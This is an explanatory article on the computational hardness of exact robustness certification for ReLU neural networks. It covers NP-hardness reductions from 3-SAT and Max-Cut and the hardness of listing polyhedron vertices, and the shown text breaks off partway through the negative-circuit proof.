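# Why exact robustness certification is computationally hard, and how it relates to listing the vertices of a polyhedron

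## What is exact robustness certification, and what do polyhedra have to do with it?

Exact robustness certification is the problem of deciding whether a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. In the typical case, the network is an image classifier, and the set contains all the pictures that can be made by slightly changing the pixels of a picture it labels correctly. The question is whether any of these pictures gets a different label. "Exact" means that the answer must be a correct yes or no on every instance. The problem belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems rather than testing for them. Testing is not enough here because the allowed pictures form a continuum, and a test run covers only finitely many of them.

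For networks built from ReLU units, a very common kind, certification is a question about polyhedra, the flat-sided shapes that linear inequalities cut out of space. It is also NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture is false. In 2008 Leonid Khachiyan and colleagues published a proof that listing all the corners of a polyhedron is hard too. The two problems are related because at least one of the worst inputs in a box around a picture is always a corner of a polyhedron. Whether the hardness of listing corners explains the hardness of certification depends on details that need some background first.

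### The question, stated precisely

Suppose the network takes d numbers as input (for example, the grey values of d pixels), returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an input x₀ whose correct class is c. The margin at an input x is the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive where the network predicts c, and zero or negative where another class ties with or beats c. The network is robust on a region around x₀ if the margin is positive at every point of that region. We can compare c with each of the other classes separately, so it is enough to consider one of them at a time.

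The region is usually a norm ball, which contains all inputs within some distance ε of x₀. If distance means the largest change to any one coordinate, the ball is a box, and each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes over all coordinates. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, instead ask how far x₀ is from the nearest input with a different label. That distance determines whether the label can change within any given ε, and a method that answers this yes-or-no question for any ε can approximate the distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

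The field's annual contest tests tools on much the same question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be that a classifier of handwritten digits keeps its label within ε of one image. A tool earns points by proving that the property holds or by producing a counterexample, and a wrong verdict loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, since the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. They have no equally simple way to check that a property holds, and this asymmetry reappears below in the definition of coNP.

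### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). If z ≤ 0, the unit is off and outputs 0; if z ≥ 0, it is on and outputs z. Both cases give 0 at z = 0. An activation pattern records whether each ReLU unit in the network is on or off.

For a fixed pattern, the scores are a linear function of the input x ("linear" here allows a constant term). In the first layer, each z is linear in x. The units that are on pass z along unchanged and the others output zero, so the layer's outputs are also linear in x. The second layer forms weighted sums of those outputs, which are again linear in x, and the same step repeats until the scores come out. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) writes the result as Tx + t, where t is a constant vector and the matrix T is the product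 of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of the units that are off set to zero.

The pattern also determines where this formula applies. Each unit that is on requires z ≥ 0, and each unit that is off requires z ≤ 0. For a fixed pattern, every z is linear in x, so n units give n linear inequalities in x, which define a polyhedron. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) keeps each unit's z and output as separate variables, which gives a polyhedron in a larger space. Its projection onto the input coordinates is the original polyhedron, and one can copy its inequalities directly from the weights without multiplying matrices.

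### Polyhedra, polytopes and vertices

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. It may be unbounded, like a half-plane or an infinite wedge. A bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. A vertex is a corner of a polyhedron, meaning a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polyhedron. A triangle has three vertices, but some polyhedra, such as a half-plane, have none. Because the allowed region in a robustness problem is bounded, each activation pattern occupies a (possibly empty) polytope within the box, and together these polytopes fill it. Jordan and colleagues prove that neighbouring polytopes meet along a common face, and that this remains true after a box has cut them off.

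We can describe a polytope by listing its inequalities, or by listing its vertices and taking everything that lies between them. One list can be far longer than the other. A box in d dimensions needs only 2d inequalities, a lower and an upper limit per coordinate, but it has 2^d vertices. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 1,568 inequalities and roughly 10^236 vertices. The reverse is true of the Manhattan ball, which has 2d vertices and 2^d flat sides. Vertex enumeration is the task of finding the vertices from the inequalities, and the polytopes that come from a neural network are always given as inequalities.

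Vertices matter for robustness because the smallest margin on a region with flat sides occurs at a vertex of one of its pieces. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices. The margin is linear on each activation pattern, so its value at a point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, and an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. The smallest margin on each piece therefore occurs at a vertex, and the smallest of these is the smallest margin on the whole region. A Euclidean ball has a curved boundary, and its smallest margin may occur there. Jordan and colleagues solve quadratic programs for a ball, while linear programs suffice for a box.

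### A network with two units

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units with

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The first unit switches between inactive and active at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the second at the line x₁ − x₂ = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles that meet at the centre.

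| z₁ | z₂ | Triangle | Margin on it | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0,0), (1,1), (1,−1) | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
| on | off | (0,0), (1,1), (−1,1) | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | on | (0,0), (1,−1), (−1,−1) | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | off | (0,0), (−1,1), (−1,−1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The triangles share corners, so there are five vertices. The margin is 0.5 at (1,1) and (1,−1), and 2.5 at the other three. The lowest margin, 0.5, is the exact worst case, and because it is positive, the network is robust on this box. Every point on the edge between (1,1) and (1,−1) has this margin, so a worst point need not be a vertex, though at least one vertex is always a worst point. On a box from −r to r, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 2.5 − 2r. This reaches zero at r = 1.25, which is the distance from the centre to the nearest failure.

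In this example the worst points happen to be corners of the square, but checking only the corners of the allowed region can miss failures. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1. The margin is 0.9 at both ends of the interval but −0.1 at x = 0. The network creates a vertex at that point, inside the allowed region, because its units switch there.

### Finding the worst vertex without listing the others

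Finding the maximum or minimum of a linear function over a polyhedron given by its inequalities is a linear program, and some efficient algorithms solve linear programs without listing the vertices. One method, based on the table, is to list every vertex of every piece and evaluate the margin at each, but this is unnecessary for a single piece.

A linear function can be minimised over a box without listing the corners. Setting each coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive, and to its upper limit otherwise, finds the best of 2^d corners in d decisions. In other polyhedra the constraints interact, but the minimum can still be found without listing every vertex. The simplex method starts at one vertex and moves repeatedly to a neighbouring one with a lower value until there is none. Interior-point methods go through the inside and finish after a number of steps that grows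 only polynomially with the size of the inequalities. Proving that the answer is correct doesn't require the other vertices either. On the first triangle in the table, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 alone proves that it never falls below 0.5. The point (1,1) attains that value, so 0.5 is the minimum.

One correct algorithm for exact certification therefore takes each activation pattern, combines its inequalities with those of the box, and uses a linear program to minimise the margin subject to them. It skips patterns that no input produces. The network is robust if every minimum is positive.

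### Too many patterns

The problem with this algorithm is how many times it has to run. Each unit is on or off, so n units allow 2^n patterns, though some may not occur for any input. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three units, where three lines cut the plane into seven regions. The eighth pattern, with all three units off, never occurs. For one layer of n units on d inputs, the number of full-dimensional regions is at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For three units on two inputs, this bound is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

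This bound is useful only when the network has few inputs. Once d is at least n, it equals 2^n. For example, a small network with a 784-pixel input image and a single hidden layer of 300 units allows 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Fewer patterns are possible within a small box, since many units stay on or off throughout it. But if 100 units can still switch, 2^100 patterns remain, and checking them all would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that solved a billion linear programs per second.

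Adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces even when the network has a single input. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four units that folds the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag of four straight segments, each covering the full range from 0 to 1. Applying the same zigzag again splits each segment into four, so L layers give 4^L pieces. Ten such layers contain 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces, whereas a single layer of 40 units can produce at most 41.

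### P, NP, coNP and reductions

This shows only that one naive algorithm is slow, not that certification is hard. As we saw with the box, having 2^d candidates doesn't always make the problem hard. We need complexity theory to draw conclusions about every possible algorithm.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of that Millennium Prize problem, lists linear programming among the natural examples of problems with efficient algorithms. The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have certificates, which are short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every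 clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three terms, as in "P or Q or not R". A satisfying choice is itself a certificate, because it is easy to check against each clause, even though it may be laborious to find.

Deciding whether some input in the box has margin zero or less is a problem in NP. An activation pattern can serve as the certificate, and it takes just n bits. The bad input itself is a more obvious choice, but its coordinates might in principle have endless decimals. Given the pattern, the checker writes down the inequalities, adds the condition that the margin is at most zero, and uses a linear program to decide whether any point satisfies them all. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, remarks that verification researchers have been re-proving this result for a decade, and that the argument is the simplest case of a theorem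 Eduardo Sontag published in 1985.

Robustness is the opposite question, whether every input in the box has a positive margin. Its no-answers have short certificates, and problems with this property make up the class coNP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify this "for every input" form. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, returns a correct yes or no on every instance. The difference between the two forms doesn't matter for running time, because swapping the answers of an algorithm for one gives an algorithm for the other. This is why people call certification NP-hard without saying which form they mean. The difference does matter for proofs, because a failure of robustness always has a short certificate, whereas most researchers doubt that robustness always has one.

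A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To show that a problem A is NP-hard, we take a problem B already known to be NP-hard and reduce it to A. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of B into an instance of A with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for A would also give a fast algorithm for B. The proof that certification is NP-hard reduces 3-SAT to it by building a network from each formula.

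NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow is convinced that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson puts the odds at 96%, after lowering them to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time. NP-hardness does not depend on that hypothesis, but it concerns only the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

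A reduction shows that certification is hard only if it translates a known hard problem into certification. The reverse translation proves nothing about certification, just as solving an addition problem by a very difficult method doesn't make addition difficult. For example, a verifier that settles robustness by listing vertices can be slow if listing vertices is hard, but another verifier may not need the list.

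## Why is exact certification NP-hard?

The reduction from 3-SAT turns each formula into a network and a condition on its outputs, so that some input produces outputs meeting the condition exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it.

### From a formula to a network

Bollig builds the network for an example with four variables and three clauses:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

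The network has one input xᵢ for each variable Xᵢ, with xᵢ = 1 if Xᵢ is true and xᵢ = 0 if it is false. In a clause, 1 − xᵢ represents the negation of Xᵢ. Suppose for now that every input is 0 or 1.

Each clause gets one ReLU unit. If a, b and c are the values of the clause's three terms, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three terms are false, the unit outputs 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is true, a + b + c is at least 1, so the unit outputs 0 and the result is 1. The ReLU caps the result at 1. A plain sum would give 3 for a clause with three true terms, and the surplus could make up for another clause with no true terms.

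The sum of these results, y, is the number of clauses that the input satisfies. In the example, making X₂ and X₃ true and the other two false gives y = 3, so the formula is satisfiable. Making all four false gives y = 2, because the first clause fails. In general, a formula with k clauses is satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives y = k.

But a network accepts any real numbers, and fractions break the construction. If every input is 0.5, then every term is 0.5 too, with or without a "not". The terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so y = k for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones. Restricting the input region doesn't help, because a region defined by linear inequalities contains every point between any two of its points. Bollig therefore adds two more ReLU units per input, which compute

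bool(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so bool(x) is zero only when that distance is 0.5, that is, when x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5, bool(x) is −0.5.

The output condition is now that y = k and bool(xᵢ) = 0 for every i. An input meets this condition exactly when it is a satisfying assignment. A formula with d variables and k clauses needs 2d + k ReLU units, which is 11 for the example, so constructing the network takes polynomial time.

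### From several outputs to one margin

This condition concerns several outputs at once, whereas robustness concerns a single number, the margin. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, merge everything into one output. Their network has one hidden layer, and its inputs lie in the box where each xᵢ is between 0 and 1. It computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − 0.5| − Σ ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

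where the first sum runs over the d inputs and the second over the clauses. The first sum is at most d/2, and it reaches d/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty, which is zero only if the terms of every clause add up to at least 1. So y never exceeds d/2, and it equals d/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments.

Let the margin be d/2 − y. If the formula is satisfiable, the margin is zero at each satisfying assignment, so another class ties with the correct one there and the network is not robust. Otherwise, the margin is positive on the whole box and the network is robust. Deciding robustness is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

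### The original proof and its repair

The reduction goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a complete verifier of the same name. An appendix gives a proof that verification is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof had a gap in the NP-hardness part and another in the part showing membership in NP.

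The clause units are the same as Bollig's. The trouble lies in the gadget that should keep the inputs near 0 or 1. For a small number ε, it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and the output condition requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues state that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But for any x between ε and 1 − ε, both units output 0, and the condition allows 0. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that for ε up to 0.5 the gadget accepts every x between 0 and 1, so it excludes nothing. The input with 0.5 everywhere then meets all the printed conditions for every formula, and an unsatisfiable formula produces a network that has a bad input anyway. Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with bool(x), and Bollig's notes follow their version.

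The other gap is in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues use the bad input as the certificate, but do not show that one with a polynomial number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead, and derive the missing bound from the corresponding linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So if a bad input exists, a short one exists too, and the certificate used by Katz and colleagues works.

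Katz and colleagues later published an extended version of their paper. According to Sälzer and Lange, it repairs the gadget in a slightly different way but leaves the membership argument unchanged. Sälzer and Lange also found a mistake in a proof by Ruan and colleagues, who treated every negative number as "false". This fails once the network adds numbers, because −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs.

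### How little the network needs

If the reduction depends on some unusual feature of the networks it builds, ordinary networks might be easier to certify. Sälzer and Lange tested for this by removing such features one at a time.

In one variant, each ReLU unit receives only one input with a non-zero weight. This variant needs no clause units, because once every input is 0 or 1, "at least one term is true" is the same as a + b + c ≥ 1, and this linear inequality can go directly into the output condition. The only ReLU units left are the two per input that compute bool(x), which is used to restrict the input to 0 or 1. This restriction makes the problem hard. Linear inequalities over the real numbers form a linear program, which is easy to solve, but the same inequalities over zeros and ones can express any 3-SAT formula.

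The networks above use the weights −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a trained network is unlikely to contain exactly these values. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number, for any rational choice of the two non-zero numbers. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on special values, though this doesn't show that training tends to produce hard networks.

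Exact certification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. The number of activation patterns is then bounded too, and each pattern requires solving only one linear program. With no ReLU units, a single linear program is enough.

### A shorter route through graphs

Another reduction, from Max-Cut, needs no gadget for zeros and ones. Max-Cut is a problem about graphs, which consist of vertices and edges that join pairs of vertices. (These vertices are unrelated to the vertices of a polyhedron.) A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is NP-complete.

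Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes the network in a remark. It has one input per vertex, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units per edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, the two units add up to

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

because one of them outputs the difference and the other outputs zero. The network's output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges.

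If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs describe a cut, with the zeros in one group and the ones in the other. Each edge between the groups contributes 1 and every other edge contributes 0, so the output is the size of the cut. Fractional inputs can't give a higher output than the largest cut, because the output is a convex function of each input when the others are held fixed, which means that its graph never bends downwards. A convex function on an interval has its maximum at an end of the interval, so we can move the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time, without lowering the output, until we reach a corner of the box. The maximum over the box is therefore the size of the largest cut.

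The smallest interesting case is a triangle, with three vertices, three edges and six ReLU units. The output is |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. Here is what happens from an arbitrary starting point:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Move x₁ to 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Move x₂ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Move x₃ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

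The cut in the last row separates the first vertex from the other two and contains two edges. No cut can contain all three edges, since two of the three vertices are always in the same group. The maximum is therefore 2. The property "the output is at most 2" holds on the box, but "the output is at most 1.9" fails at (0, 1, 1).

We turn the general problem into a robustness question by defining the margin as k − 0.5 minus the output. The network is then robust exactly when every cut has fewer than k edges. Cut sizes are whole numbers, so the margin is either at least 0.5 everywhere or at most −0.5 somewhere, and the answer no longer depends on how we treat ties.

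Moving the inputs one at a time proves that some corner is best, but it may not find that corner. On a larger graph, it can stop at a cut that no single move improves, even though a better cut exists. For a linear function over a box, we could choose the best value of each coordinate separately. Here the best value of xᵢ depends on the inputs of the neighbouring vertices, whose best values depend on their own neighbours. The corners of the box are easy to write down one by one, so the hard part is choosing among them.

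### Small regions and other shapes

The problem is just as hard on a box much smaller than the one from 0 to 1 in every coordinate, which for an image would contain every possible picture. The output of the Max-Cut network depends only on differences between inputs, so making the box a hundred times smaller makes every output a hundred times smaller. Dividing the threshold by a hundred then gives the same problem again.

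Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove a stronger statement of this kind in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They give each edge an integer weight, which may be negative, and ask whether some cut has positive total weight. This problem is also NP-complete. Their network multiplies each |xᵢ − xⱼ| by the weight of the edge, so its output need not be convex, and the proof sorts the coordinates of the input by size instead of using convexity. The network is linear on the set of inputs whose coordinates share a given order, and its output there is a sum of cut weights with non-negative coefficients. If the output is positive anywhere, at least one of those cuts must have positive weight.

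The units have no constant terms, so doubling or halving an input doubles or halves the output. An input with a positive output therefore keeps a positive output however close we scale it to the origin, and changing the constants makes the same argument work around any other point. Froese and colleagues conclude that deciding whether the output stays at or below a threshold is coNP-hard for every region that contains a small ball. This includes boxes and Euclidean balls of any radius ε > 0, so the hardness comes from the layer of ReLU units rather than from the region.

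Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their work. This gives too little credit to Sälzer and Lange, who had already settled it for the unit box with a one-output network, apart from the treatment of ties. Froese and colleagues also acknowledge that Kulmburg and Althoff's 2021 theorem on zonotopes implies their result.

A zonotope is a polytope made up of all the sums we can get by adding one point from each of several line segments. Let each segment run from the origin to the weight vector w of one ReLU unit. In a direction x, the zonotope extends as far as the sum of all the ReLU(w·x), because each segment adds w·x if that is positive and nothing otherwise. We build one zonotope from the units that raise the output and another from the units that lower it. The output at x is then how far the first zonotope extends in direction x minus how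 far the second does. The output is never positive exactly when the second zonotope contains the first, so certifying that it is never positive means checking whether one polytope lies inside another. Testing every vertex of the first zonotope can take exponential time, because a cube in d dimensions is a zonotope made of d segments and has 2^d vertices. The theorem of Kulmburg and Althoff rules out any polynomial-time method for checking containment unless P = NP.

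### NP-complete and coNP-complete

For ReLU networks, the reductions and the short certificates together show that deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network is robust on the region is therefore coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. So unless NP = coNP, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness, whatever form the proof takes.

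Bollig shows that the same classification applies to any property of the form "for all inputs, some combination of linear conditions holds". One example is fairness, which requires that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender get the same decision. Another is the equivalence of two networks, which would let us replace a large network with a smaller one. A violation of either property again has a short certificate of one or two inputs.

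Some natural questions about networks don't have this form. Surjectivity, for example, requires every output value to have an input that produces it. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They suspect that with two or more outputs the problem is harder than anything in NP or coNP.

### Smooth activations

The hardness proofs build their networks from ReLU units, and the proof of membership in NP relies on a ReLU having two linear pieces. Sälzer and Lange extend the membership proof to every activation function with finitely many linear pieces. The certificate records which piece each unit is on, and a linear program checks whether some input matches that record and satisfies the problem's constraints.

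The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh, another common activation, have no linear pieces. There is therefore no finite list of patterns to guess from, and fixing the state of each unit doesn't leave a linear program. The conditions involve exponentials, and even checking exactly whether an expression built from exponentials is positive can be difficult. *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that whether exact verification is decidable for these networks, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, depends on contested hypotheses.

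Bollig formalizes part of the difficulty with a logical language for stating properties of networks, in which "for all" and "there is" can alternate freely. The networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so statements about these networks can express multiplication as well as the exponential function. Deciding every statement in the language is therefore equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and exponentials. Bollig says it is unknown whether such an algorithm exists. A robustness question uses only a small part of the language, so it could be decidable even if the full language is not.

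The usual workaround is to allow a tolerance. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a version in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within a distance δ of the bad region, and "no" if every input keeps it more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. An input rounded to finitely many digits can serve as the certificate, because the gap between δ and 2δ absorbs the rounding errors.

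## What did Khachiyan and colleagues prove about listing the vertices of a polyhedron?

Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) proved in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can list the vertices of every polyhedron in time polynomial in the combined length of the defining inequalities and the list. This difficulty differs from the one in the Max-Cut reduction, where the vertices were already known and the hard part was choosing among them.

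People cite this theorem under several dates. The earliest version is a 2005 technical report by Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, *Generating all vertices of a polyhedron is hard*. A short version followed in January 2006 at SODA, a conference on algorithms, and the full paper appeared in the journal *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2008. The book chapter by Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2009) is a reprint of the full paper in the *Twentieth Anniversary Volume*, which collects the major articles from the journal's 2008 anniversary issue. Leonid Khachiyan, who published the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, died while his coauthors were preparing the manuscript.

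### Measuring time against the length of the list

Any algorithm that lists the vertices of a d-dimensional box takes exponential time, because it has to print 2^d of them. That doesn't mean the vertices are hard to find, so we allow more time for longer lists. An algorithm runs in output-polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. Listing the vertices of a box is easy by this standard, because a program can count in binary from 00…0 to 11…1 and print one vertex per number.

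In *Generating vertices of polyhedra and related problems of monotone generation*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2007) compare this with two other standards. In incremental polynomial time, the wait for the next vertex is polynomial in the length of the input and the number of vertices found so far. With polynomial delay, the wait is polynomial in the length of the input alone, so the algorithm doesn't slow down as the list grows.

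NP-hardness is about yes-or-no questions, so the task of listing a polyhedron's vertices is replaced by such a question: given the polyhedron and some of its vertices, does it have any others?

An output-polynomial listing algorithm would answer this question in polynomial time. Suppose the algorithm takes at most t steps on a polyhedron of the given size with at most k vertices. Given a list of k vertices, we run the algorithm for t steps. If it finishes, we compare its output with the list. If it is still running, the polyhedron has more than k vertices, so the list is incomplete. So if the question is NP-hard, no output-polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP.

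The converse also holds. Boros and colleagues show that an algorithm that only decides whether a list of vertices is complete can be used to find a missing vertex. Take the square with x and y between 0 and 1, and the incomplete list (0,0), (1,0), (0,1). Each of the four inequalities holds with equality on one side of the square. We go through the sides in turn and ask whether the list is missing a vertex there. Nothing is missing on x = 0 or y = 0. A vertex is missing on x = 1, so we keep that equation and check only the part of that side where y = 1. A vertex is still missing, so we keep y = 1 too. The two equations determine the missing vertex, (1,1). This takes one question per inequality, and repeating it produces the whole list in incremental polynomial time. An output-polynomial algorithm for listing vertices therefore exists exactly when an incremental one does.

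A missing vertex is a short certificate that a list of vertices is incomplete, so deciding whether another vertex exists is in NP, and deciding whether the list is complete is in coNP. Similarly, an adversarial example is a short certificate that a model is not robust, so deciding whether a model is robust is in coNP.

One way to test whether a list of vertices is complete is to follow the polyhedron's edges. These connect all the vertices, directly or through other vertices, so the list is complete if every edge from a listed vertex leads to another listed vertex or goes off to infinity. This works well when no more inequalities meet at a vertex than are needed to fix it. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026) describes reverse search, the standard method for this case, as linear in the number of vertices, up to a polynomial factor in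 the dimension and the number of inequalities. But when many more inequalities meet at a vertex, it can have exponentially many edges, and Khachiyan and colleagues construct polyhedra with such vertices in their proof.

### Negative circuits

The proof starts with directed graphs and only turns to polyhedra at the end. A directed graph consists of nodes joined by one-way connections called arcs. Each arc has a weight, which may be negative. A circuit is a closed route along the arcs that visits no node twice, and it is negative if the sum of its weights is less than zero.

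Khachiyan and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, given a weighted directed graph and a list of some of its negative circuits, deciding whether the graph has any others is NP-complete. This remains true if the weights take only two different values. With a single value the problem would be easy, because either every circuit would be negative or none would.

Finding one negative circuit, or showing that there is none, is easy because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Listing all the circuits regardless of sign is also easy, using a simple backtracking search. The problem becomes hard only when we want to list all the negative circuits without going through the others.

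### Building a graph from a formula

The reduction translates each logical formula into a graph and a list of circuits. Khachiyan and colleagues illustrate it with the formula

(X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃).

It has three variables and three clauses, and nine places where a term occurs.

The graph is a ring with seven main nodes, u₀ to u₆. The stretch from u₀ to u₃ represents the variables. Two parallel paths lead from u₀ to u₁, one for X₁ and one for "not X₁", and X₂ and X₃ follow in the same way. The stretch from u₃ to u₆ represents the clauses. Three parallel paths lead from u₃ to u₄, one for each term of the first clause, and the other clauses follow in the same way. An arc of weight −1 from u₆ back to u₀ closes the ring.

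Each occurrence of a term lies on one variable path and one clause path, and the two paths meet in a small gadget. It has six nodes, a, b, p, q, r and s, and six arcs:

- The variable path runs p → a → b → q, with weights 1, −2 and 1.
- The clause path runs r → b → a → s, with weights 1, −2 and 1.

Both paths have total weight 0. They pass through a and b in opposite directions, and a circuit can't visit a node twice, so it can use only one of them. A circuit's route through the variables therefore restricts its route through the clauses.

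Each gadget shares its outer nodes p, q, r and s with the rest of the ring. For a clause path, r and s are the main nodes at the two ends of the clause. If a term occurs several times, its gadgets are in a row on the variable path, and the q of one is the p of the next. For example, the path for X₁ goes through two gadgets because X₁ occurs in the first and second clauses.

The example graph has 28 nodes: the seven main ones, an a node and a b node for each of the nine occurrences, and three that link consecutive gadgets. It has 55 arcs, six for each occurrence plus the closing arc. In general, a formula with n variables, m clauses and L occurrences gives 3L + m − n + 1 nodes and 6L + 1 arcs.

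Every gadget contains a trivial negative circuit, whether or not the formula can be satisfied. This circuit goes from a to b and straight back, with weight −4. The list given with the graph consists of these trivial circuits, nine in the example, and the problem is to decide whether the graph has any other negative circuit.

### Why another circuit means a satisfying assignment

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable, and take the assignment in which X₁ is true and X₂ and X₃ are false. On the variable side, the circuit follows the paths of the false terms, "not X₁", X₂ and X₃. This uses up their gadgets and leaves the gadgets of the true terms free. On the clause side, the circuit must go through one true term in each clause. It can go through "not X₃" in the first clause, "not X₂" in the second and the other occurrence of "not X₃" in the third.

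This circuit goes through four gadgets on the variable side and three on the clause side. Each gadget adds three arcs, so with the closing arc the circuit has 22. The gadgets contribute 0 and the closing arc −1, so the circuit is negative, and it isn't on the list. The same assignment also allows X₁ in the first clause, which gives a different circuit, so circuits and assignments don't correspond one to one. The proof only needs the existence of each to imply the existence of the other.

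In the other direction, we have to rule out negative circuits that leave the intended paths. Inside a gadget, a circuit could enter on the variable path at p and leave on the clause path at s. Khachiyan and colleagues check every case:

| Part of the gadget that the circuit uses | Weight |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| p → a → b → q, the variable path | 0 |
| r → b → a → s, the clause path | 0 |
| p → a → s | 2 |
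| r → b → q | 2 |
| both p → a → s and r → b → q | 4 |

These are all the cases, because a circuit that used both a → b and b → a would just be a trivial circuit. Switching from one path to the other skips the arc of weight −2, so it adds 2 to the total weight.

So any circuit that isn't on the list picks up a weight of 0, 2 or 4 in each gadget. The only arc outside the gadgets is the closing arc, which has weight −1. A negative circuit that isn't on the list must therefore use the closing arc and pick up 0 in every gadget, since a single shortcut would raise its total weight to at least 1. This means it never changes paths. It follows one of the two paths for X₁ from u₀ to u₁, then one of the two for X₂, and so on through the variables, and then takes exactly one path through each clause.

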